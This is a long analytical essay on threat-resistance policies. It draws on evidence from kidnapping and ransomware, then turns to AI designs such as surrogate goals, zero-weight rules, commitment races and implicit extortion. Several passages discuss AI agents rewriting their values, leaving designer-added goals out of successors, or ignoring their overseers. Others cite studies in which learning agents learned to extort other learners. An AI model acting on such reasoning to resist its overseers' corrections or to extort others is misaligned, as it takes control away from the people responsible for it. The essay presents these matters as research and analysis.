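Refusing to pay spares many people captivity, but more hostages die. At the British rate, refusal benefits potential hostages only if captivity is at least 10% to 16% as bad as death. At the American rate, it benefits them only if captivity is at least 22% to 30% as bad. Someone facing months in a cell might agree that captivity meets the first threshold but be unsure about the second.

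Refusal probably caused fewer deaths than the comparison suggests. The jihadists were at war with the United States and Britain and wanted revenge regardless of either government's ransom policy. Non-jihadist captors killed only 6% of their British hostages, and some of these captors wanted money that private parties would pay. But jihadists also regarded France as an enemy, yet freed French hostages much more often. New America found that more French hostages died after France moved towards refusing to pay in 2010. This is better evidence that refusal has an effect, though it comes from few cases.

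The table also leaves out people killed in attacks funded by ransoms. New America estimates that ransoms provided no more than 4% of the Islamic State's income in 2014, but they may have mattered more to smaller groups with few other sources of money.

### Italy's freeze on families' assets

In March 1991 Italy passed a law that let the authorities freeze the assets of kidnap victims and their close relatives. By the middle of the decade, kidnapping for ransom had almost disappeared. But the decline began before the law passed, so it is unclear how much the law contributed.

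*Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021), a study of the Calabrian mafia, uses records of 688 kidnappings across Italy from 1968 to 2012. Of these, 511 took place between 1974 and 1984, about 46 a year, but only 102 in the following ten years. Most of the fall therefore came before the law. Barbieri and Mete call the law a weak explanation and give more weight to political pressure, better policing and harsher treatment of kidnappers. At Luino, in the north, the security forces killed a gang of four before a planned abduction. The drug trade also offered the mafia an easier way to make money.

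The law probably didn't stop the payments either. The Independent's *Hostage freed* reports that the kidnappers of the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini collected five billion lire despite the freeze. Barbieri and Mete think the state probably kept paying intermediaries in secret. A family whose money is frozen still wants its relative back, so it has a strong reason to find money elsewhere.

Vannini, Detotto and McCannon take a more favourable view of such laws in *Ransom Kidnapping*, writing that limiting a family's ability to pay reduces kidnappings, although it may also affect how many hostages die and how long kidnappers hold them. Both accounts could be partly right, because a freeze may have hastened a decline already under way. The national totals can't separate its effect from those of policing and political changes in the same years.

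Paying did not reliably end a kidnapping. Cesare Casella's family paid one billion lire in 1988, seven months after his abduction. The kidnappers called this a first instalment and asked for two billion more. They held him for 743 days, until he freed himself from the stake they had tied him to.

### Ransomware

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many gangs also steal files and threaten to publish them, and some now do this without locking the files. These crimes provide far more cases than kidnapping does, and many more of the victims now refuse to pay.

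Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports estimates by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, that the share of victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. But the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50% in 2025. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this number has kept rising. Gangs listed 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, the most on record, and the number of active groups rose from 91 to 117 in three months.

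Ransomware gangs publish lists of victims to punish those who don't pay, so a rise in listings may not mean that refusal has failed to discourage the gangs. SANS Institute's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?* reports a suggestion that listings could be rising because more victims refuse, so gangs have to carry out more of their threats.

Suppose gangs list every victim that refuses to pay and no others. At the 2024 payment rate, 1,000 attacks would produce 362 listings. At the 2025 rate, 763 attacks would produce 543. Listings would have risen by half while attacks fell by almost a quarter. Real lists do not fit this assumption exactly, since gangs sometimes post old cases. A record number of listings suggests that gangs carried out many threats, but it does not establish that there was a record number of attacks.

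The gangs' income has hardly fallen. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* puts it at about $820 million for 2025, compared with a first estimate of $813 million for 2024. Fewer victims paid, but the median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000.

Estimates of how many victims pay also differ a good deal:

- SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025* reports a rate of 23% among the clients of Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks.
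- DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) gives figures from another response company, S-RM, whose payment rate rose from 14% in 2024 to 24% in 2025.
- Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports a fall from 50% to 21% in a year among a security company's negotiation cases. That is nine payers out of 18 followed by about six out of 29.
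- Sophos (2026) found that 48% of victims with encrypted data paid, close to the average for the past four years.

Sophos may have found a higher and steadier payment rate because it counted only victims who had lost access to their data. Victims whose data was stolen but still accessible to them have less reason to pay. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) puts their payment rate at 15% in the second quarter of 2026.

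Many of these victims refuse because paying gets them little. When police broke up the LockBit gang in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes leaked messages that identified several victims who had paid another gang to keep their cases secret. A company that has good backups and expects the thieves to keep its data even if it pays can refuse without any policy on threats, so its refusal is weak evidence about an agent known to refuse even when paying would prevent serious harm.

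One gang, CL0P, provides a useful series because it repeated the same method. It broke into software that many organisations used, stole their files and demanded money from each of them. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) gives these estimates, from which the number of payers follows:

| Software attacked | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Payers |
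|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | More than 25 |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | Nearly 20% | 20 to 30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% | 50 to 75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | None recorded |

The gang attacked again in 2025, through Oracle's business software, and again made very little. The estimates are based on cases that Coveware handled, so they may leave out other payments to CL0P. Still, the gang kept attacking long after most of its targets had begun refusing to pay.

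Low costs help explain why. CL0P could profit at a far lower payment rate than the one in three needed in the button case. It reportedly used a flaw that traded for a few hundred thousand dollars, and could then threaten each extra victim for almost nothing. If the flaw cost $300,000 and a typical payment was $400,000, one payment would cover the purchase even if 999 other organisations refused. Publishing stolen files also costs very little, so refusals hardly add to the gang's expenses.

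Gangs can also look for victims more likely to pay. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes high-volume attacks on mid-sized companies, which face lower demands but pay more often than average. Coveware also expects some gangs to go back to locking data instead of stealing it, since victims are more willing to pay to recover their files.

North Carolina banned payments by public bodies in 2021, and Florida did the same in 2022. In July 2025 the British government said it planned to ban payments by public bodies, including schools and hospitals, and by operators of critical infrastructure. These bans cover victims who often pay. Sophos found that 72% of local and state government organisations did, more than in any other sector. A legal ban is more credible than a company's promise not to pay. But gangs could turn to private companies, as Argentina's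 guerrillas did, and Italy's experience suggests that some public bodies would look for ways to pay in secret.

### One refuser among twenty targets

A threatener can also gain by punishing a target who will never pay, because other targets are watching. Armstrong argues this in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*.

Suppose the threatener in the button case has twenty targets and demands $1,000 from each. One refuses. Pressing that target's button costs the threatener $500, and the other nineteen then pay. The threatener gains

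19 × $1,000 − $500 = $18,500

With only one target, pressing the button after a refusal would waste $500. But if nineteen other targets are watching, pressing it is worthwhile when it raises each one's chance of paying by more than 2.6 percentage points. Armstrong adds that the threatener may want somebody to resist, because if all twenty would otherwise grudgingly pay $500 each, it would collect only $10,000.

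A zero-weight rule would not protect the refuser from a threatener who punishes it to frighten others, since the threatener isn't trying to influence the refuser. The refuser could prove beyond doubt that it will never pay and still be the best target to punish. If the harm fell on animals, the threatener would be hurting them to frighten those who protect someone else.

Each refuser is safer when more targets refuse. A threatener that punishes every refusal is $1,500 worse off for each target that refuses instead of paying, so with twenty targets it still makes a profit if thirteen refuse but loses money if fourteen do. If it punishes only one refuser, chosen at random, as an example, a lone refuser is certain to be punished, while each of twelve has about an 8% chance. In the earlier example, refusing was better than paying when this chance was below 9%, so at least twelve targets would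 have to refuse for refusing to be the better choice for each of them.

Armstrong thinks the incentives reverse when many threateners face a single target. A government that pays one group of terrorists invites threats from all the others, so it has good reason to refuse even if refusing leads to heavy losses. A group that carries out its threat has no other targets to intimidate. With many threateners and many targets, Armstrong finds the outcome hard to predict and expects that several patterns could be stable.

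Kidnappings of Westerners often belong to this last kind. The Islamic State held hostages of several nationalities, ransomed some and beheaded others. Jenkins suggests that terrorists may kill American hostages partly to increase their leverage over other governments. Some of the American deaths in the table may therefore have helped extract ransoms from Europe. Ransomware gangs do something similar when they publish the names of victims who haven't paid.

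The argument doesn't apply to ordinary bargaining. A piano seller who storms out over a reasonable offer will not frighten other buyers into paying more, because they can buy a piano from someone else.

### Agents that can read one another's policies

Whether refusal is better depends on how often threateners target known refusers and known payers, and how often they carry out refused threats. Research on kidnapping gives only a rough ratio between the rates at which refusers and payers are targeted. If paying leads to 26% to 87% more kidnappings, refusers face 53% to 79% as many kidnappings as payers. Applying that ratio to the button case, refusal is better only if threateners carry out fewer than 13% to 19% of refused threats. Jihadists killed American hostages much more often than that, though at least some of them would have killed their hostages whatever the ransom policy.

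Software agents that could read one another's policies might deter threats better than governments have. A threatener would know whether an agent really refuses to pay, and would find any secret arrangement to do so. A threatener that wanted only the concession, and had no other targets to impress, would then have no reason to threaten an agent that refuses. The human evidence probably understates how well refusal would work against such a threatener, but it is little help in estimating how common such threateners would be among AI systems.

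Better information would also make it easier to find the agents that pay. A kidnapper who can't tell payers from refusers may give up if enough people refuse, which protects the payers too. If every policy were visible, the kidnapper could skip the refusers and target the payers. Payers might then face more threats than before, and so might any hostages they would pay to protect.

If the threatener's own policy is open too, and the nineteen other targets can already see that it would carry out its threats, making an example of a refuser would teach them nothing. If they can't see this, the threatener would still have a reason to spend the $500 on punishing one, and it could choose its victim knowing exactly what each of the others would pay.

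## Would an agent keep such values, and what if the other side commits first?

A policy that threateners can read deters them only if they expect it to last. An agent might reconsider and change its values, or a threatener might commit before the agent does.

### Why an agent might delete a decoy

Agents usually have good reason to keep their goals. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, an AI that makes paperclips considers changing its goal to making thumbtacks. It judges the change by how many paperclips would result, so it keeps its goal. But an agent can also have a goal that, by its own standards, it would do better without.

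Yudkowsky's essay on Arbital gives an example. Let *V* be an exact description of human values. The designer adds a second term, *W*, so that the AI maximises

*U* = *V* + *W*

Under *W*, the worst possible outcome is for a certain number to appear on a piece of paper. The number is 17 more than a hash computed from a short text by a standard procedure, so nobody would write it by chance. Anyone who wanted to extort the AI would threaten to write the number. If an error flipped the sign of the AI's goal, the AI would fill the universe with slips of paper bearing the number, which is no worse for people than filling it with paperclips. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that Yudkowsky came up with this proposal independently of its own work on surrogate goals.

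Yudkowsky thinks the design would fail because *U* is not reflectively stable. An AI guided by *U* strongly wants to prevent the inscription, and it can see that nobody would ever produce one unless an AI wanted to prevent it. It would therefore leave *W* out of any successor it built.

Yudkowsky doesn't discuss the threats that would then return to *V*. They matter little if *W* outranks everything else, but a surrogate goal like Baumann's is only slightly worse than the real goal in the agent's eyes. Take the agent that dreads a brass sphere, and suppose that threateners carry out 4 threats in every 100. Leaving payments aside, the agent would judge its options like this:

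| How bad the agent thinks one sphere is | Keep the surrogate | Delete it, so threats return to the money | Add a second surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,010 | $40,040 | $40,000 | $0 |
| $10,000,000 | $40,000,000 | $40,000 | $0 |

With the milder dread, deletion saves the agent only $40, so it wouldn't make the change if doing so cost $41. The last column is a bigger problem. The agent now cares about spheres, so it has the same reason to protect them as its principal had to protect his money. It might come to dread a brass cube, then a brass cone, and so on. This would do the principal little harm, since all these objects are worthless to him, but the agent could waste a lot of money convincing threateners of each new dread.

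Yudkowsky suggests fixing *W* by choosing an event that nobody minds but that would happen at least once anyway, such as a certain crystal forming in a cave. An AI that dreads the crystal has a reason to build successors that will prevent it. If ten crystals would form naturally and each counts as a $10,010 loss, leaving *W* out would cost the AI $100,100 by its own reckoning. The designer has to keep the dread mild, or the AI will neglect everything else to prevent crystals. Baumann wanted a surrogate goal that almost never affects behaviour, and this fix gives up some of that advantage. However, the AI's efforts to prevent crystals would also be evidence that its dread is real. I doubt the fix is enough by itself, because the AI could build a simple machine to prevent the crystals and still leave *W* out of its successor.

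A comment on the essay uses the argument to object to Yudkowsky's preferred design, an AI with no description of fates worse than death. People would leave those fates out to resist blackmail and errors, and the AI could change its own values for the same reasons. Extinction would be the worst outcome it recognises and therefore the best threat against it, so it might want a successor that minds extinction less.

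### Would an agent keep the zero-weight rule?

An agent that already gives no weight to harm created as leverage has no reason to change. Restoring the weight would turn it into a payer, which in the button case loses an average of $900 a year, and would prevent only some suffering that the agent doesn't care about. The agent would pay up to $900 a year to stop its designers from restoring the weight.

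An agent that still cares about hostages would judge the rule by its current values, and might adopt it to reduce the number of hostages. It would have to weigh that benefit against the rescues it would no longer attempt. If it trusted itself to refuse demands, it could get the same deterrence without giving up those rescues, so the rule appeals mainly to an agent that expects to give in.

If an agent's values have changed completely, it won't regret the change when a threatener hurts a hostage, because it no longer cares about that harm. The AI in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* changes its goals to win people's trust. It keeps the new goals even after it becomes too powerful to need that trust, because it now judges everything by them. It even searches itself for a hidden routine that would restore the old goals, since its earlier self might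 have planted one and given it false memories.

People can't change themselves so thoroughly, and designers may want a way to reverse the change. Suppose an overseer who still cares about the animals will restore the weight after a threatener carries out three threats. The threatener can then spend $1,500 on three acts of cruelty and collect $1,000 from every later threat that succeeds. An expiry date creates a similar problem, because a threatener can promise the cruelty for the day after.

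### Would moral reflection bring the concern back?

An agent might also reconsider the rule because it is trying to find out what is right. It would ask why one animal's pain matters and another's doesn't, when the only difference is the motive for hurting them. One answer is that ignoring pain inflicted as leverage deters threats, but that is a reason to have the rule, not to believe that the pain doesn't matter.

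The British philosopher Derek Parfit insisted on this distinction in a dispute with David Gauthier about rationality. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) imagines a demon that rewards people for believing that no act is rational unless the person doing it is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. The reward would make the belief useful but not true. Parfit also reports an objection by Shelly Kagan, which concerns a theory that implies we should believe a rival theory because the belief would benefit us. If the first theory is true, its rival is false, and if the first theory is false, its implications about what we should believe don't matter.

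Kagan's objection also applies to the zero-weight rule. If hostages' suffering matters in full, that may be a good reason to build an agent that ignores it, but the agent will be wrong about what matters. If the suffering doesn't matter, there was no need to protect hostages. So an agent whose values follow its moral conclusions would probably start caring about the suffering again. An agent with a fixed weight could accept every step of this argument and still do nothing to help the second animal.

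### Acting on a disposition that has failed

Parfit's main example involves two people on a desert island who can each see what the other is disposed to do. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, and hopes to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other sensibly becomes a threat-ignorer to stay free, since the threat-fulfiller can see that threats no longer work. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller says he will blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit thinks it would be irrational to refuse, even though it was rational to become a threat-ignorer.

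Gauthier argued that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. At first he accepted that the threat-ignorer should therefore refuse and die. He later added the condition that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. In reply, Parfit supposes that the disposition once saved the man's life. On the revised view, the man should still refuse to hand over the coconut, even though a rescue party has just landed and he would be free within hours if he complied. Parfit thinks Gauthier would have to retreat further and say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is still beneficial. But then a threat-ignorer should give up the disposition as soon as it becomes disastrous.

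In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his earlier defence of carrying out failed threats. Suppose a farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane unless her neighbour goes on helping. If he stops helping anyway, letting the lane decay leaves her worse off than if she had never made the threat. Now suppose she gets help with her harvest by promising to help with his. Keeping the promise takes effort, but she is still better off than if they had each harvested alone. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to honour a commitment only if doing so leaves one better off than if one had made no commitment.

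A general policy of making and enforcing threats can pass this test even when enforcing one of them harms the agent, because the policy's other benefits may outweigh that harm. Gauthier rules out "apocalyptic" threats, which would harm the agent more if carried out than the whole policy could benefit it. He also suggests, without developing the idea, that the rational response to threateners may be a policy of resistance.

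Gauthier's test also limits resistance. If refusing saves the target $900 a year, making up for one executed threat takes 12 years when the harm is $10,000 and 1,112 years when it is $1,000,000. A target that followed the test would refuse the smaller threat if it expected the policy to last long enough, but it would give in to the larger one, so threateners who knew this would make larger threats.

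Parfit seems right that a useful disposition can lead to irrational acts. But a threatener only needs to know what the target will do, whether or not it is rational. Parfit accepts that it can be rational to make oneself unable to respond sensibly, and uses a case from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to keep them, and beats his children because he loves them. Parfit says that taking the drug was rational and that these acts are an unwelcome side effect. The zero-weight rule is like a milder version of the drug, with the side effect that the agent won't rescue anyone from harm created only as leverage.

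### Commitments to ignore commitments

In a hypothetical town, nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion. A new mayor with embarrassing secrets has a hypnotist make her unable to give in to blackmail on live television, and the blackmailers give up. Her successor plans to do the same on her first day in office, but on election night the local crime boss sends her a film of himself being hypnotized to blackmail her whether or not she has had the treatment.

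Suppose the mayor loses 10 and the boss gains 20 if she gives in, while she loses 100 and he loses 1 if she refuses. If she sees the film before her appointment, she does better to cancel the appointment and pay. If she had gone first, he would have done better to leave her alone. Each can also gamble on binding themselves without knowing what the other has done. The boss does better to bind himself if he thinks there is more than a 4.8% chance that she is still free to pay. If the mayor expects to have to pay otherwise, she does better to bind herself as long as she thinks there is less than a 10% chance that he is already bound. Both conditions can easily hold at once, and then both go to the hypnotist and she loses 100.

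The mayor could resolve never to open a video from a criminal, since a commitment she doesn't know about can't influence her. But a boss who is already committed to blackmail will blackmail her anyway. She could also commit to ignoring any commitment to ignore hers, and he could commit to ignoring that commitment in turn. Neither side has a natural advantage, because "never pay" and "always blackmail" both disregard what the other side does. If each side left the decision to a computer program that first ran the other's program to see what it would do, neither program would ever finish.

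Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study irrevocable commitments that can depend on other people's commitments. They start from the secret letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. In their story, an enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its submarines to strike if the prime minister's letter calls for retaliation, so a letter meant to deter an attack would cause one.

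A threatener could do the same to the designers of an AI system. It might announce that it will torment a thousand animals if they build an agent with *w* at 0. The finished agent wouldn't care, but the designers do, and they decide what to build.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient if the ability to make such commitments never changes its outcome, whatever order the players commit in. A game with a simple threat, like the button case, is not resilient, because the threat works only if the threatener can bind itself.

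Some games are resilient, meaning that committing first gives no advantage. The paper compares two systems for holding a buyer's money until a sale is complete. In one, a seller who commits first can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that arrived, and so to lose a deposit. The other does the same job and is resilient. Designers can therefore sometimes remove the advantage of committing first by changing the rules, though checking whether a game is resilient is very hard in general.

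### Racing to lock in a demand

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, unless the other has just done the same. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that agents who care only about consequences are "bullies", since they will threaten anyone who might give in, and also "cowards", since they adapt to whatever others have already committed to. Such agents gain by committing early, where "early" is defined by what an agent knows when it commits, not by clock time.

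In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs compete for a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand during this delay, and their demands then add up to 120%.

Whether an AI should risk committing depends on the chance, *p*, that the other AI has already locked in its demand. Suppose two uncommitted AIs would share equally, an uncommitted one would accept 40% from a committed one, and a clash between two committed ones would leave both with nothing. Committing then brings 60 × (1 − *p*) on average, and waiting brings 40*p* + 50 × (1 − *p*), so committing is better if *p* is below 20%. If each AI puts *p* at 10%, both commit and clash.

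Agents can also clash without being greedy. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs each commit, perhaps years before they meet, to punish bullying. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing $100, but one of them can use no more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives $33 to the AI with the limit and $67 to its rival. If each insists on the solution that suits it, they demand $117 between them.

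The essay argues that even intelligent agents may not see this coming, because the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough. It also argues that AI systems might do worse than people, who rarely fight over threats. One reason is that people can't bind themselves for life on a whim, whereas an AI might only have to alter its code. The essay gives the example of a toddler who threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky that she couldn't make the threat binding. It presents all this as a serious possibility, without claiming to be certain that the problem is a big one.

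### What conditional commitments solve

An AI could make its commitments conditional. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both gain by cooperating, but each does better individually by defecting. If one player submits a program that cooperates only with an identical program, the other no longer gains by defecting. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* calls the dilemma a collective action problem, in which the players agree on the outcome they want and need only a way to reach it. In a bargaining problem, the players want different outcomes, and this kind of commitment can't settle which one they get.

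In the 60% example, each AI could promise to withdraw its demand if it clashed with the other's. DiGiovanni points out that the other AI would then have a strong incentive to demand a lot, since it would expect its rival to back down. Each may therefore prefer an unconditional demand. A compulsory waiting period before commitments became binding would reveal the clash in time, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because whichever AI was known to withdraw would still lose.

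Another proposal, from Yudkowsky, is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also gets less than it would from a fair one. An agent that thinks half is fair might accept 48% if the other gets 49%, then 46% if the other gets 48%, with the rest wasted. Two agents with somewhat different ideas of fairness should still reach a deal, and neither gains by claiming that a larger share is fair. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* objects that an AI may refuse to take part if it expects its rival to back down, since, as with surrogate goals, less harmful conflict could encourage the rival to demand more.

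Renegotiation programs make the clash less destructive but don't prevent it. In DiGiovanni's example, one AI demands half of the influence over a successor's values, and the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they still fight, but the second AI doesn't set off the device.

Updateless agents, which choose a policy before taking any observation into account, don't escape the race either. They can avoid some foolish commitments by following the policy that a wiser version of their earlier self would have chosen. But an updateless agent won't let the other side's demand influence its own if that would weaken its position. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that two such agents are back in a game of Chicken in which both move at once. Each will drive straight if it initially believes the other is likely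 to swerve, and their initial beliefs aren't guaranteed to match. Updateless agents can still learn about each other, but they have to decide beforehand, based on their initial beliefs, which facts may change what they do.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could resist such pressure by not simulating its rival until it had committed itself. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that the method could keep a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

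### Which instability is worse for each proposal

A refusal policy is most at risk from a threatener that commits first. The agent still cares about the hostage, so once the threatener has committed, the agent faces the same bad choice as the second mayor. It can avoid this by committing early, but if it does so before it knows whether refusal is worthwhile, it may bind itself to a policy that gets hostages killed. Waiting to find out gives the threatener time to commit first.

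A threatener gains nothing by committing before it meets an agent with *w* at 0, though the hostages may still suffer. The zero-weight rule is more likely to fail because an agent that takes ethics seriously, or its overseers, may conclude that the suffering matters after all. The surest way to prevent this is to build an agent that ignores both moral argument and its overseers, but few people would want such an agent.

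Yudkowsky's *W* would probably not survive the agent's own reflection, but a surrogate goal might if the agent dreads the surrogate outcome only slightly more than real harm. Threateners may not believe the agent has this goal, but according to Baumann, the agent would then be no worse off than before. The greater danger is that a principal who fears losing the race to commit may lock in a demand before the agent has a surrogate goal. At that point he has the most to lose from a clash, because there is no surrogate to take his place.

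## What if the motive is hidden?

An agent that ignores harm created as leverage gives threateners a reason to lie about why they do harm. If it disregards cruelty meant to influence it, but would pay $1,000 to stop the same cruelty on a badly run farm, a threatener has an incentive to buy a farm, treat the animals cruelly, and pass the cruelty off as bad management.

### A one-in-ten doubt

Suppose the $10,000 of harm in the button case is certain unless the target pays $1,000, and let *p* now stand for the probability that the harm is leverage. A target with a zero-weight rule counts the harm at (1 − *p*) × $10,000, so it pays whenever *p* is below 0.9. A threatener can therefore succeed if the target believes there is more than a 10% chance that the harm isn't leverage.

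In general, the target pays as long as *p* is below 1 − demand/harm. For a demand of $1,000:

| Harm | The target pays if *p* is below | Doubt the threatener must keep alive |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| $10,000 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| $100,000 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |

A threatener with a poor disguise can therefore make up for it by doing more harm. If his disguise is better, he can demand more money instead, up to almost $5,000 at *p* = 0.5.

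### Harm presented as a side effect

Chemical plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate far more than carbon dioxide. Under a United Nations scheme called the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), plants in developing countries could destroy the gas and earn credits, which industrialised countries bought to meet their climate targets. The CDM Meth Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* points out that the credits could be worth more than the refrigerant. A plant then had a reason to make refrigerant just to have HFC-23 to destroy. No plant threatened anyone, and even gas made for the credits could pass as an ordinary by-product.

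The plants' own paperwork raised suspicions. EIA (2010), a report by an environmental campaign group, says output at many plants matched the amounts eligible for credit. Two plants produced waste at a higher rate once they could claim credits. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* also found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 in periods without credits. According to Think to Sustain, one plant stopped making HCFC-22 until it became eligible for credits again.

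Something similar happened in Russia under a related scheme. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) investigated it in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* and found that waste gases rose dramatically after crediting began, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. But Kollmuss says in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* that "we can not prove the fraud", and a Russian expert rejected the accusation.

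A manager who stopped trying to reduce waste gas once the gas became profitable would leave the same records as one who made it on purpose. This hardly matters for a zero-weight rule, which depends on whether the plant would have produced the gas if nobody would pay to destroy it. Comparing periods with and without credits gives good evidence of that, even if it doesn't prove fraud.

### Extortion without a demand

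A threatener can also leave out the demand. In *Implicit extortion*, Christiano describes a manipulator that never says what it wants but does damage whenever the target fails to do it. The method works well on reinforcement learning systems, which try out actions and repeat those that bring reward.

The manipulator first bribes the system by returning $20 for every $10 it sends, so the system learns to pay regularly. The manipulator then gradually cuts the bribe and starts doing damage when no payment arrives, increasing the damage as the bribe shrinks. The system has no incentive to detect the switch, since avoiding a loss favours paying just as much as receiving a bonus did. Eventually it pays almost every time, and the manipulator has to punish it only when it tries not paying.

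Christiano supposes that each payment is $100, that the manipulator must spend $500 to do $150 of damage, and that the system experiments with refusing 10% of the time. Over ten rounds, the manipulator collects $900 and spends $500, for a profit of $400. The system loses $1,050, which is less than the $1,500 it would lose if it refused every time and the manipulator kept punishing it. The manipulator would probably give up, because punishing ten refusals would cost it $5,000, but a system that refuses only occasionally never learns this.

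Let ε be the share of rounds in which the system experiments. Christiano's rule is that the scheme can be profitable when

payment efficiency × destructive efficiency > ε

Payment efficiency is what the manipulator gains for each dollar the target gives up, which is 1 here. Destructive efficiency is the damage done for each dollar the manipulator spends, which is 0.3 here. The rule is approximate, and at a price of $100 the manipulator breaks even when the system experiments one time in six. Christiano thinks experimenting even 10% of the time is high for important decisions, because few organisations try something drastic that often just to see what happens.

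Setting *w* to 0 doesn't solve this, because the system counts the $150 as an ordinary loss unless something has already labelled it as leverage, and the label may be hard to get right. Suppose a manipulator runs a smear campaign every time a company changes its product. The company sees only that people get angry after each change, which might well be their honest opinion. Systems that plan ahead are also vulnerable if they learn from experience what follows an action but not why. So are organisations that drop a policy because it has "always worked out badly".

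Researchers have trained software to steer other learners in roughly this way. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) had two copies of a small language model, which couldn't exchange messages, play simple games repeatedly. One copy adjusted its play after each episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, adjusted only after five episodes, so it could learn how its own moves changed its opponent.

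| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt, in which both gain by coordinating | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

Chicken is the closest match to implicit extortion. The shaper stopped swerving early in training, and its opponent learned to swerve. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent earned less than it could have by always defecting, so it was making a mistake, not just giving in to pressure. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) describes a purer kind of extortion in that game, in which a fixed strategy takes an unequal share but still leaves a learner better off cooperating. The learner could escape by punishing the extortion if it realised that its opponent might also change. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024)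 found that agents trained to account for their opponents' learning learned to extort naive learners without anyone programming them to.

These games are much simpler than business or politics, and the agents could only choose between two moves. But the games show that one learner can exploit another without stating a demand that the target could refuse.

### Third parties, and threateners who really want the harm

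A threatener can get someone else to do the harm. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling mentions using "thugs and sadists" to collect extortion, because they will carry out a threat that didn't work when their employer might not. They also make the motive harder to identify, because a sadist might have hurt the victim anyway. The employer may be able to hint at the harm instead of ordering it. Schelling quotes the sociologist Erving Goffman, who observed that a person who only hints at something can later deny having said it.

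The third party may also be innocent. Suppose a landowner buys the field that the builder meant to cross, and charges so much for access that the cheapest route now runs past the neighbour's house. The builder truthfully says that he only wants a road. The neighbour will find no ulterior motive however thoroughly she investigates him, while the landowner waits for her to offer money for the field.

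A threatener can hide its motive most thoroughly by coming to want the harm for its own sake. It might change its own preferences, or create a successor with different ones, so that destroying the target's money is worth $600 to it. Pressing the button costs $500, so it would now press even if the target could never pay, and it would accept $1,000 not to. By most of the definitions considered earlier, it is making an offer rather than a threat, as the builder was.

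This change also solves the threatener's credibility problem. In Baumann's model of private information, the target doesn't know whether the threatener would gain by carrying out the threat. In the button case, the target pays if it thinks the chance of this is above one in ten. If threateners who don't want the harm never carry out their threats, all the harm that happens comes from threateners who do want it. A zero-weight rule then protects the target no better than an ordinary concern for its money.

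A designer could try to close this gap by asking where the preference came from, and ignoring the harm if the preference exists only because it influences targets. That would catch a successor built for that purpose, but other cases are less clear. Suppose a company trains a thousand negotiating agents and keeps the ones that earn the most. If a taste for destruction increases earnings, the agents the company keeps will have it, although nobody planned this. Human vindictiveness may have spread for much the same reason, since people who take revenge are less tempting to attack. A rule that also covered preferences that evolved this way could end up ignoring much ordinary human cruelty.

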